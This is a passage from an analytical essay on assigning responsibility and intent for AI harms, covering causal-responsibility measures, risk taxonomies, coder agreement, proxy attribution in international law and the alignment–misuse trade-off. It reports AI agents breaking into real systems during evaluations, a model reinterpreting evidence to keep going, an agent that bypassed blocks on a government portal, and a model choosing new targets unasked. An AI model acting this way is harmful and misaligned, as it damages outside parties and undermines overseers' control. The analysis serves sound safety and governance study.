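In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure causal responsibility with a number instead of asking only whether an act was a cause. They start with an election won 11–0. No single vote was necessary, so a test of necessity implies that none of the voters caused the victory. They therefore also count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in slightly different circumstances. Their full definition adds conditions to exclude acts that had no real effect.

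An actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on this actor. In an 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining six can change the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters can already change the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

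Suppose 700 agents attack a company. Any one of them would have got in alone, but none could have if the developer had configured the test properly. (About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that each could have succeeded alone.) One agent would make the difference only if the other 699 had not attacked, so its degree of responsibility is 1/700. The developer's configuration makes the difference without any other change, so the developer's degree of responsibility is 1.

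Each agent's degree of responsibility depends heavily on how many agents the attack needs. If it needs m of the 700, then 700 − m others would have to hold back before one agent's participation made a difference to the outcome, so each agent's degree is 1/(701 − m).

| Agents the attack needs | Others that must hold back | Degree for each agent | Degree for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 1/700 | 1 |
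| 350 | 350 | 1/351 | 1 |
| 690 | 10 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 700 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers measure how close each actor came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total. The degrees in the top row add up to 2, with 1 from the developer and 1 from all the agents together, while those in the bottom row add up to 701. The top row therefore does not show that the developer was 700 times as guilty as an agent, or that it bore half the guilt.

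The result can also depend on how someone models the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. In a simple model that ignores the order, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model, Billy's degree is 0, because his rock never touched the bottle, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows for Billy throwing and missing. Likewise, if one of the 700 agents got in first, its degree could be anywhere from 1/700 to 1, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

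Halpern later admitted that the definition was "naive" and suggested alternatives. One is to use 1/2^k, which falls much faster as k grows and would reduce each voter's responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Another is to give some actors more weight than others. He reports some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, though later work suggests that they also consider how many ways an actor could become decisive.

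Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility leaves out intentions, as they acknowledge, which is its greatest limitation for a scheme based on intent. Halpern considers a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either would have been enough, the lightning and the arsonist each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if the fire needed both, each has a degree of 1. Because the two score the same in either case, the measure can help identify who mattered to an outcome, but not who was trying to bring it about.

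Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what people know. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the actor considers possible, weighted by their probability. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

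If a tester started an evaluation believing that the chance of an open connection was 5% and that an open connection would certainly lead to an intrusion, the tester's degree of blame would be 0.05. As with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, the calculation can instead use what the tester should have believed. The degree of blame is then 1 if a routine check would have revealed the connection. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented its incidents, so 1 seems more appropriate for whoever should have made those checks.

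The model's part is harder to express as a degree, because changing the model would only have made an attack less likely. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At those rates, a newer model would have avoided the harm in at least 50 of every 80 runs in which Mythos 5 caused it, or about 63%, while isolation would have kept the harm in all 80 from reaching anyone outside. This supports ranking the misconfiguration first while still counting the model's part. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results show about the real world.

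### The three cases under the published schemes

The next table applies the main schemes to the three cases to show how their questions work. It doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, since several schemes were meant for much larger harms. For Critch and Tsimerman's scheme, the table again replaces intent to kill with intent to enter a real system without permission.

| Scheme | Espionage campaign | Misconfigured evaluations | Medicare portal |
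|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | By mistake | By mistake |
| *TASRA* | State weaponisation, if the operators count as creators | Bigger than expected, or diffusion of responsibility | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference if OpenAI knew of the risk |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organisational risk or rogue AI | Rogue AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, possibly with misalignment | Mistake or misalignment | Misalignment, if the agent knew that OpenAI didn't want this |
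| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Accident (an amplifier) or misalignment | Misalignment |
| *The AI risk repository* | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional, or AI, intentional | AI, intentional |
| Critch and Tsimerman, adapted | State | AI, or unintentional | AI, or unintentional |

Every scheme attributes the espionage to people, even though Claude did most of the work. This seems right, since someone who hires removal men to steal furniture is still the thief, even if the men do most of the lifting. Claude's share of the work also matters because it affects which people are able to attack. Anthropic argues that less experienced and less well-resourced groups can now potentially carry out operations of this kind.

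The schemes disagree most about the evaluations. *TASRA* asks what a technology's creators expected. If the technology is the test, its creators expected no effect outside it, so the harm was "bigger than expected". If neither Anthropic nor Irregular was mainly accountable, the case falls under "diffusion of responsibility" instead. If the technology is the model, one could even argue for "wilful indifference", given the industry's public warnings about AI.

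Critch and Tsimerman's transferred-intent rule does not make the testers the actors. They asked for an attack on a mock target they were entitled to attack, so they had no harmful intent to transfer to the real companies. That leaves only the AI system, and whether it qualifies depends on the model. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. If a mistaken belief in permission rules out intent, the case counts as unintentional.

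Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the classification of this case depends on what the models knew, and Anthropic changed its mind about this. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

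The study of Mythos 5 shows why the change was reasonable. Researchers restarted the model partway through the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. The revised label is also less favourable to Anthropic's own product, which makes it somewhat more credible than the first one.

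Most of the schemes classify the AI system as the actor in the Medicare intrusion, but the public evidence is thinner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His remark describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't establish whether it understood the blocks as a refusal or as a technical problem. If it understood them as a technical problem, Shah and colleagues might call the intrusion a mistake.

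Live Science also quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, who argues that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in gaps in its instructions. On this view, the label "AI" understates the part played in the intrusion by whoever wrote the research task and gave the agent its tools. He is right that no instruction can cover everything. But a human researcher given the same vague instructions would probably not have broken into a government website, so the gaps are only part of the explanation.

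### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even with a full record of who did what, it may be difficult to find anyone who deserves the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described one version of this in 1980 as the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may have known little, and to blaming the whole organisation, which lets each official avoid answering for their own part. He preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew.

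Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility helps with some cases in which many people contribute to one outcome. Suppose ten managers vote unanimously to release an unsafe system, and six votes would have been enough. Four managers would have to change their votes before any other manager's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. Now suppose ten engineers each notice a fault and stay silent, though any one of them could have stopped the release by speaking up. Each engineer's silence was necessary for the release, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. On this measure, the fact that nine others could also have spoken up does not reduce an engineer's responsibility.

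A responsibility gap arises when nobody meets the conditions for blame, unlike the problem of many hands, in which many people contributed and it is hard to divide the blame among them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that learns from experience can develop behaviour that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming them would then be unjust, and that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

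Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, such as bombing soldiers who have surrendered, and considers who could be responsible. The programmers could not foresee every choice of a system designed to choose for itself. The commanding officer did not order the crime, and if the weapon really is autonomous, the officer's orders did not determine what it did. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

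One reply is that responsibility does not require anyone to predict the exact act. The owner of an aggressive dog can be blamed for letting it off the lead without knowing whom it will bite. Anthropic could not have predicted that a model would publish a malicious package, but it had deliberately asked a capable system to attack things, and could foresee that this would be dangerous on an open network. That case probably involved an ordinary failure to check the network rather than a responsibility gap. The reply also becomes stronger as incidents accumulate, and after the disclosures of July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

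Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame but deny that this is always wrong. Engineers build bridges to a tolerable level of risk. If a bridge that meets a reasonable standard collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame, and nobody concludes that building bridges is unethical. The people who set the standard are responsible if it was too low, and the builders are responsible if the bridge didn't meet it. This way of assigning responsibility works well where a reasonable standard exists. The letter from Blunt Rochester's office calls for federal standards on testing and containment, which suggests that AI evaluations still lack such standards.

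Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of using it. Anthropic's promise to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible is a similar but weaker commitment, made after the event and concerned with repairs, not penalties. Such a promise ensures that somebody has to answer questions and put things right, but it doesn't make that person guilty of what the machine did, so anyone who shares Sparrow's concern about deserved blame may find it unsatisfying.

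The remaining gap is therefore mainly a mismatch between blame and harm. A company may deserve only moderate blame for a careless test, even if the test causes enormous harm. If nobody wanted the harm, there may be no one whose guilt matches it. Many industrial disasters involve the same mismatch, but more capable AI systems could make it larger. A legislature can still require companies to pay for harm that was not their fault.

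### When a state answers for a proxy

"State-sponsored" is a common label for hackers, but sponsorship alone does not make their acts the state's under international law. The main rule is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. It attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state if they were acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct.

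Courts have disagreed about how much control this requires. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that although the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, this did not make their violations of the laws of war American acts. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard, "overall control", for organised armed groups. A state meets this standard if it helps to plan or coordinate a group's military activity as well as funding or equipping it, even if it does not order each act. The International Court of Justice rejected this standard for state responsibility in 2007 and kept its own.

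The difference could decide the espionage case. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes, but its report describes no instructions from a government. If the group was a unit of an army or intelligence service, its acts were the state's own, and no test of control is needed. If it was a private contractor that a ministry told to spy on particular companies, those instructions are enough to attribute the spying to the state. But if a ministry only paid the group and later accepted whatever it stole, that would probably not meet the effective-control test. Critch and Tsimerman's first-match rule might still put the campaign under states in all three situations, if officials intended the intrusions.

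Both standards make it hard to blame a state without good evidence, which reduces the danger of retaliation against the wrong one. But they also let governments act through loosely controlled groups and deny responsibility. International law partly addresses this problem with a separate duty. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A state that tolerates hackers on its territory may therefore breach its own obligations even if their attacks are not attributable to it.

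Article 8 covers persons and groups of persons, and an AI agent is neither. When officials direct an agent at a target, lawyers can treat the agent as equipment and its attack as the officials' conduct. Responsibility is less clear when the agent exceeds its orders. Il Foglio describes a session in which a model failed to exploit one vulnerability, judged the target to be of little value, and looked for a better target without being asked. If a soldier on duty did something similar, the state would normally be responsible, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority, but it might not be responsible if a private proxy did it. A government could therefore avoid responsibility for its agents' excesses by treating them as proxies, so it seems better to apply the stricter rule for officials to any AI agent that a state itself operates.

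## Whether different people assign the same categories

Two people can agree on every fact about an incident and still classify it differently. One person might classify Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations as unintentional harm by humans, and another as intentional harm by an AI system. If such differences are common, any count of intentional AI harms depends heavily on who classified the incidents.

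Inter-rater agreement is how often independent people give the same case the same category. The causal taxonomy in *The AI risk repository* is well suited to studying this agreement because the repository's team has applied the taxonomy to well over a thousand risks and others have used it on real incidents.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The March 2026 version of the repository contains 1,725 risks, which the team extracted from 74 documents that classify AI risks. Each risk is an entry in one of these documents, such as a paragraph on biased lending, and need not describe something that has happened. The team coded 1,480 of the risks by entity, intent and timing. "Entity" means whoever or whatever the document treats as the main cause, which is roughly the "actor" in other schemes.

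The table gives the definitions as they appear on the repository's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It also gives the results for 2026 and for the 2024 version, which had 777 risks from 43 documents.

| Variable | Category | Definition | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "Due to a decision or action made by humans" | 34% | 38% |
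| | AI | "Due to a decision or action made by an AI system" | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | "Due to some other reason or ambiguous" | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | "Due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | "Due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | "Without clearly specifying the intentionality" | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "Before the AI is deployed" | 10% | 13% |
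| | Post-deployment | "After the AI model has been trained and deployed" | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | "Without a clearly specified time of occurrence" | 24% | 25% |

### How the team revised Yampolskiy's scheme

The team started from Yampolskiy's grid of timings and causes. To code risks with it, they split "cause" into two variables, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the AI system and one for whether anyone intended it. For example, "on purpose" became external and intentional, and "independently" became internal and unintentional.

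Three coders tried this version on a sample of risks. They found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They also noticed that they were mostly recording who or what had acted. The team therefore replaced "cause" with "actor". It also moved Yampolskiy's "environment" from intent to actor, since the coders had used it only when there was no actor.

After two coders ran a second trial, the team reduced each variable to two main categories and "other". Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team therefore changed the word to "entity". Two coders thought the definitions of intent were not specific enough, and the team wrote more detailed and less circular ones.

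This procedure made the categories fit the risks, but it did not test whether other people would use them the same way. After the change from "actor" to "entity", coders still have to decide whether a system did something or someone used the system to do it.

The simplification also removed the separate code for risks with both internal and external causes. The final version puts these under "other", along with risks whose source is vague about the cause. The published totals therefore don't show how many risks involve people and AI systems acting together, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude.

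### What the totals count

In the 2026 version, the most common combination is intentional harm by humans after deployment, at 18% of risks. Unintentional harm by AI after deployment is second, at 14%. Across all timings, about 23% of risks are human and intentional, 20% are AI and unintentional, 9% are human and unintentional, and 8–10% are AI and intentional. The even split between intentional and unintentional risks therefore comes mainly from intentional harm by humans and unintentional harm by AI.

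These percentages reflect what people have written about AI, not how often harms occur. If ten documents describe the same danger, it enters the repository ten times. The repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, that describe some nearly identical risks. It also doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, so an offensive chatbot reply counts as much as an engineered pandemic.

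The totals depend heavily on which documents the team includes. AI's share fell from 51% in 2024 to 42%. If the team left its old codes unchanged, AI was the entity in only about a third of the newly coded risks, which alone would explain the fall. The fall may therefore not mean that researchers have become less worried about what AI systems do. A single document's subject can also affect the balance. For example, a 2024 taxonomy by Marchal and colleagues contributed only risks that the coders marked as human and intentional.

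The figures for intent hardly changed between the versions, but this is not evidence that the coding is reliable, because two coders can both label 35% of risks intentional while choosing different risks.

### Malicious use, misalignment and multi-agent risks

The repository also sorts risks into 24 types of harm. The next table shows how the coders classified three of these types by entity and intent. A dash means the repository gives no figure.

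| Entity and intent | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| Human, unintentional | – | 4% | 4% |
| Human, other | 1% | 3% | – |
| AI, intentional | 7% | 51% | 23% |
| AI, unintentional | 1% | 6% | 32% |
| AI, other | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| Other, intentional | 2% | – | 4% |
| Other, unintentional | 1% | 4% | 8% |
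| Other, other | 6% | 14% | 17% |

In the repository's group for malicious use, the coders classified 75% of cyberattack and weapons risks as human and intentional, compared with 68% for disinformation and surveillance and 77% for fraud. The shares are below 100%, even though malicious use would suggest a person acting on purpose, probably because the coders kept to the wording of each document and did not infer intent. For example, a sentence warning that AI could write malware doesn't mention a criminal, even if its author had one in mind.

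For misalignment, which the repository calls "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", 51% of risks are coded as AI and intentional. This is not the share of researchers who think AI systems can intend harm, because the result follows partly from the category's name. If a document described a system's harmful behaviour as a malfunction, the coders would probably have put it under "lack of capability or robustness", where 50% of risks are AI and unintentional and only 3% are AI and intentional. The definition of intent also contributes, since any system that pursues a goal and gets the outcome it expects meets it automatically. In the team's first version, dangers that a system developed independently counted as unintentional.

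Multi-agent risks are more scattered, and no combination accounts for a third of them. This is unsurprising, because the category includes both systems that collude and systems that fail to coordinate. The category is also small, with only about 45 risks from five documents, so recoding one risk would change a percentage by about two points.

The team suggests that a type of risk spread over many combinations may be contested or more complex than others. The spread could also mean that the coders applied the categories inconsistently. It does not measure disagreement between coders, so a second person would have to code the same risks to find out.

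### One coder for each risk

Only one of three team members coded each risk, discussing it with the others where relevant. *The AI risk repository* acknowledges that coding in duplicate would reduce bias and error, and that the team has not formally tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably. It reports that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial, but they were deciding which documents might be relevant, not categorizing risks.

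The definitions make some disagreements likely. Under the guidance on entity, harm from people "choosing poor training data" counts as human. But the guidance on intent includes the example of an AI system that inadvertently becomes biased because its training data were incomplete. One coder could attribute a loan program's bias to the people who chose the data, while another could attribute it to the program. The team attributed 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI and 13% to humans, but a different team could easily have reached different percentages.

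Intent is even harder to classify, because an "expected outcome" includes foreseen side effects. The first version of the definition listed side effects under "unintentional". The final version removed them, but in the guidance, unintentional risks still reflect "unintended consequences". A harm that someone foresees but doesn't want is both expected and unintended, so it fits both categories.

A company that trains a large model expects it to use a lot of electricity, so on a literal reading of the definition, the resulting emissions are intentional. Yet the coders marked only 10% of environmental risks as intentional and 67% as unintentional. They may have followed the wording of the documents or used "intentional" in its everyday sense. An outsider who applied the definition literally could get a very different result.

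The guidance also leaves unclear whose expectation counts. One of its examples of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has "intentionally programmed to act deceptively". The intent is the programmer's, but a coder who thinks the AI caused the harm would record the actor as AI and the risk as intentional. Much of this ambiguity would be removed if coders named whose intent they meant and recorded separately whether that person or system wanted the harm or only expected it.

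### Cohen's kappa

When two people categorize the same cases, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage on which they match. This can be misleading because people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

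Suppose two coders each classify 100 incidents as intentional or unintentional, and agree on 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Categories evenly split | One category used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say intentional | 40 | 0 |
| Both say unintentional | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first says intentional | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says intentional | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
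| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

When each coder calls half the incidents intentional, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the coders agree on 80% of incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

In the uneven split, each coder calls 90 incidents unintentional. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11. The coders still agree on 80 incidents, but they never both call the same incident intentional, so anyone studying intentional harms would get two lists with no incidents in common.

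Kappa can also seem too low when one category is rare, since a few disagreements are enough to bring it close to zero. It is therefore best to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements as well. A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right. Two coders who both treat foreseen side effects as unintentional will agree, even if those effects are intentional under the definition.

### Coding real incidents

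The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, applies the MIT scheme to 988 incidents. A language model read the reports and assigned the categories, without a person coding each incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool and presents it as a proof of concept.

The next table gives the counts. It also shows how often two coders would agree by chance if both used the categories in these proportions, and what kappa would be if they agreed on 95% of incidents.

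| Variable | Incidents | Chance agreement | Kappa at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 | 58% | 0.88 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 | 94% | 0.16 |

An agreement rate of 95% would be impressive for entity and intent but would mean very little for timing, because nearly every incident happened after deployment. A validation study that averaged agreement across the three variables would therefore overstate how well the tool handles entity and intent, which are harder to classify.

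"Other" accounts for about 1% of incidents on each variable, compared with 20–30% of the risks in the repository. This may be because real incidents usually come with more detail than general warnings do. But the language model may also assign a definite category where a careful person would choose "other".

The tool classified 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 incidents have a human entity and eight have "other". At least 127 incidents, more than one in eight overall, must therefore be classified as both AI and intentional. It is unlikely that so many AI systems intended harm. Fraud and manipulation alone account for 193 incidents, so it is more plausible that the tool sometimes named the AI as the entity because the AI had produced a deepfake, and took the intent from the fraudster who ordered it. Someone searching the database for AI systems that intended harm could then mistake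 ordinary scams for examples.

The share of intentional incidents also varies between publications that use the same source and scheme. It is 42% in the counts above, 51% in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, and "about half" in the initiative's *Incident Overview*, which uses classifications from a pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs. New incidents or changes to the tool could explain the difference.

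According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of intentional incidents has been rising, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. The rise may well be real, since convincing fakes have become cheap to make. But people submit reports voluntarily, and a fake video of a celebrity is more likely to attract attention than a hidden error in a benefits system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges this sampling bias and adds that the developers have used spot-checks to correct the tool but have not completed a systematic validation study.

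### Comparing language models with people

The best evidence on agreement so far comes from a small pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which compared several language models' classifications of ten incidents with a consensus of human experts. On the causal taxonomy, several models agreed with the consensus at least as often as the human coders agreed with one another. This suggests that the models' classifications are not arbitrary, but ten incidents are far too few to measure agreement precisely. If a model matched the consensus on eight of them, for example, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

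Agreeing with a consensus is also easier than agreeing with another person. Suppose each expert classifies 80% of incidents correctly, there are two categories, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts will both be right in 64% of cases and both be wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. If the consensus is always right, a model that matches it in 68% of cases will seem as reliable as the experts, but it will be wrong in 32% of cases, while each expert is wrong in 20%. A fairer test would compare the model and each expert with a consensus of the remaining experts.

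The pilot used one incident from each of the repository's seven domains of harm, and one more from each of the three most common domains. This helps show where a tool has trouble, but it gives rare types of incident far more weight than they have in the database. Two of the ten incidents came from domains that make up only about 4% of the 988 incidents, so the pilot's average doesn't estimate how often the tool is right overall.

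The researchers intend the pilot to prepare for a larger study. To help answer questions about actor and intent, that study would need enough incidents of the disputed kinds. If the number of incidents the tool marked as AI and intentional is close to the minimum of 127, a random sample of 100 incidents would contain only about 13 of them. It would be better to draw extra incidents from this group and have them coded by people who had no part in designing the taxonomy and cannot see the tool's answers.

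## What the category changes in prevention, company policy and law

People classify harms by actor and intent mainly to choose remedies. Disagreement between coders therefore matters mainly if different categories need different remedies, because a wrong label could then lead a company or a court to choose the wrong one.

### Measures matched to intent

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, and lists measures for each. It lists six measures for intentional risks and only two for unintentional ones. The last column of the table adds a judgement on whether each measure would also help with the other kind of case. For the first six measures, the other kind of case is an agent that attacks a company although nobody asked it to.

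| Measure | Chin's heading | Does it help with the other kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Intentional | Hardly, since no customer has bad intentions |
| Detecting and disrupting malicious use | Intentional | Partly, if the monitoring also covers the developer's own agents |
| Securing the model against theft | Intentional | Yes, if it also stops a model from copying itself out |
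| Stronger cybersecurity | Intentional | Yes, since a patched server is harder for anyone to enter |
| Safety cases for safeguards against misuse | Intentional | Yes, if the case also covers what the model does unprompted |
| Governing AI as a dual-use technology | Intentional | A little, by limiting who can run dangerous models |
| Better accountability | Unintentional | Yes, since it also gives developers a reason to screen users |
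| Analysing the causes of failures | Unintentional | Yes, since safeguards against misuse fail too |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Chin lists safety cases only as a measure against misuse, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and its guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment.

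Most of the measures therefore serve both purposes, at least in part, except those that work by finding a person with bad intentions. Even shared measures may need a different design for each purpose. A developer that guards only the entrance to its network is protected against thieves but not against a misaligned model, which is already inside.

Intent also doesn't determine the remedy for one of the most serious risks, a sudden loss of control to AI. Chin codes biological and similar weapons as intentional but codes this risk as "variable", because the system needs only enough competence to carry out a catastrophic plan. Chin's main remedy is to halt development at the right time, for example when models come close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree. A developer could apply that rule without deciding whether an AI system can intend anything.

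### When alignment makes misuse easier

A measure can also reduce the risk in one category and increase it in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this is true of some techniques for aligning AI systems. They are concerned with future systems far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their argument has three main premises:

- A misaligned system of this kind might well try to disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
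- An aligned system does what some person or group wants, and that person or group may want to dominate everyone else.
- Without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, because nobody could rely on the system to carry out a plan.

If all three are true, work that makes a system more controllable lowers the risk of an AI takeover but also makes the system a better weapon.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judgements with those of a language model. Its developers acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. In representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activity, for instance to make the model more honest, but the same method can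 make it less honest. A "corrigible" system accepts correction, so whoever gains control of it can give it new goals.

These techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it into ignoring its training. Retraining it requires access to a fine-tuning service, and changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone all three options.

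The two philosophers don't think the trade-off is inevitable. If a system served the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. A system might also be aligned only "statically", so that its goals match its users' goals now but don't follow later changes. This would make long plans for misuse harder, though the system could become misaligned as its users' goals changed. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it deceptive inputs, so it might reduce misuse without making the model easier to redirect.

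The argument is most convincing for techniques that give whoever holds the model fine control over it. It is weaker for training a model to refuse harmful requests, which companies do partly to prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model never trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous. That is true, but no company is likely to sell such a model, and teaching an already useful model to refuse probably reduces misuse.

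An alignment technique that makes misuse more likely can still be worth using. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of a takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 6%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 12.7% to 9.8%. If the chance of misuse rises to 10% instead, the combined chance rises from 12.7% to 13.6%. A developer that measured only misalignment would report the same success in both cases, which is a good reason to keep the two categories separate.

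Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about governance. They expect outside risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers to reduce one or both risks without making the other worse. They also include know-your-customer rules, which could help with both risks by requiring sellers of computing power to find out who is training large models. Openly releasing model weights is harder to judge because it lets more people misuse a model, but also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

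### Misalignment in official reports and company frameworks

Governments and companies classify misalignment differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. This classification is close to the view that misalignment is an accident.

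The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarises it, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Investigators can therefore test whether a shutdown command works without resolving the dispute about the model's intent.

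OpenAI lists risks differently in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks as the EU code. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach, while the newer document applies parts of it to specific legal obligations.

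The difference between the lists matters for manipulation. OpenAI said it left persuasion out of its 2025 Preparedness Framework because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi quotes this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators now has a tier for manipulation, so a regulator's choice of categories can apparently make a company assess a risk that its own scheme left out.

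A company can list dangerous capabilities without predicting who will use them. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether a criminal directs it, a state steals it, or it acts unprompted. But the company still has to choose safeguards, which depend on the adversary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from 2025, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against it. A model with dangerous skills in biology would not have triggered them.

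Other developers made different choices. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework treated misalignment as a separate risk alongside misuse. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had no separate threshold for misalignment, but once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

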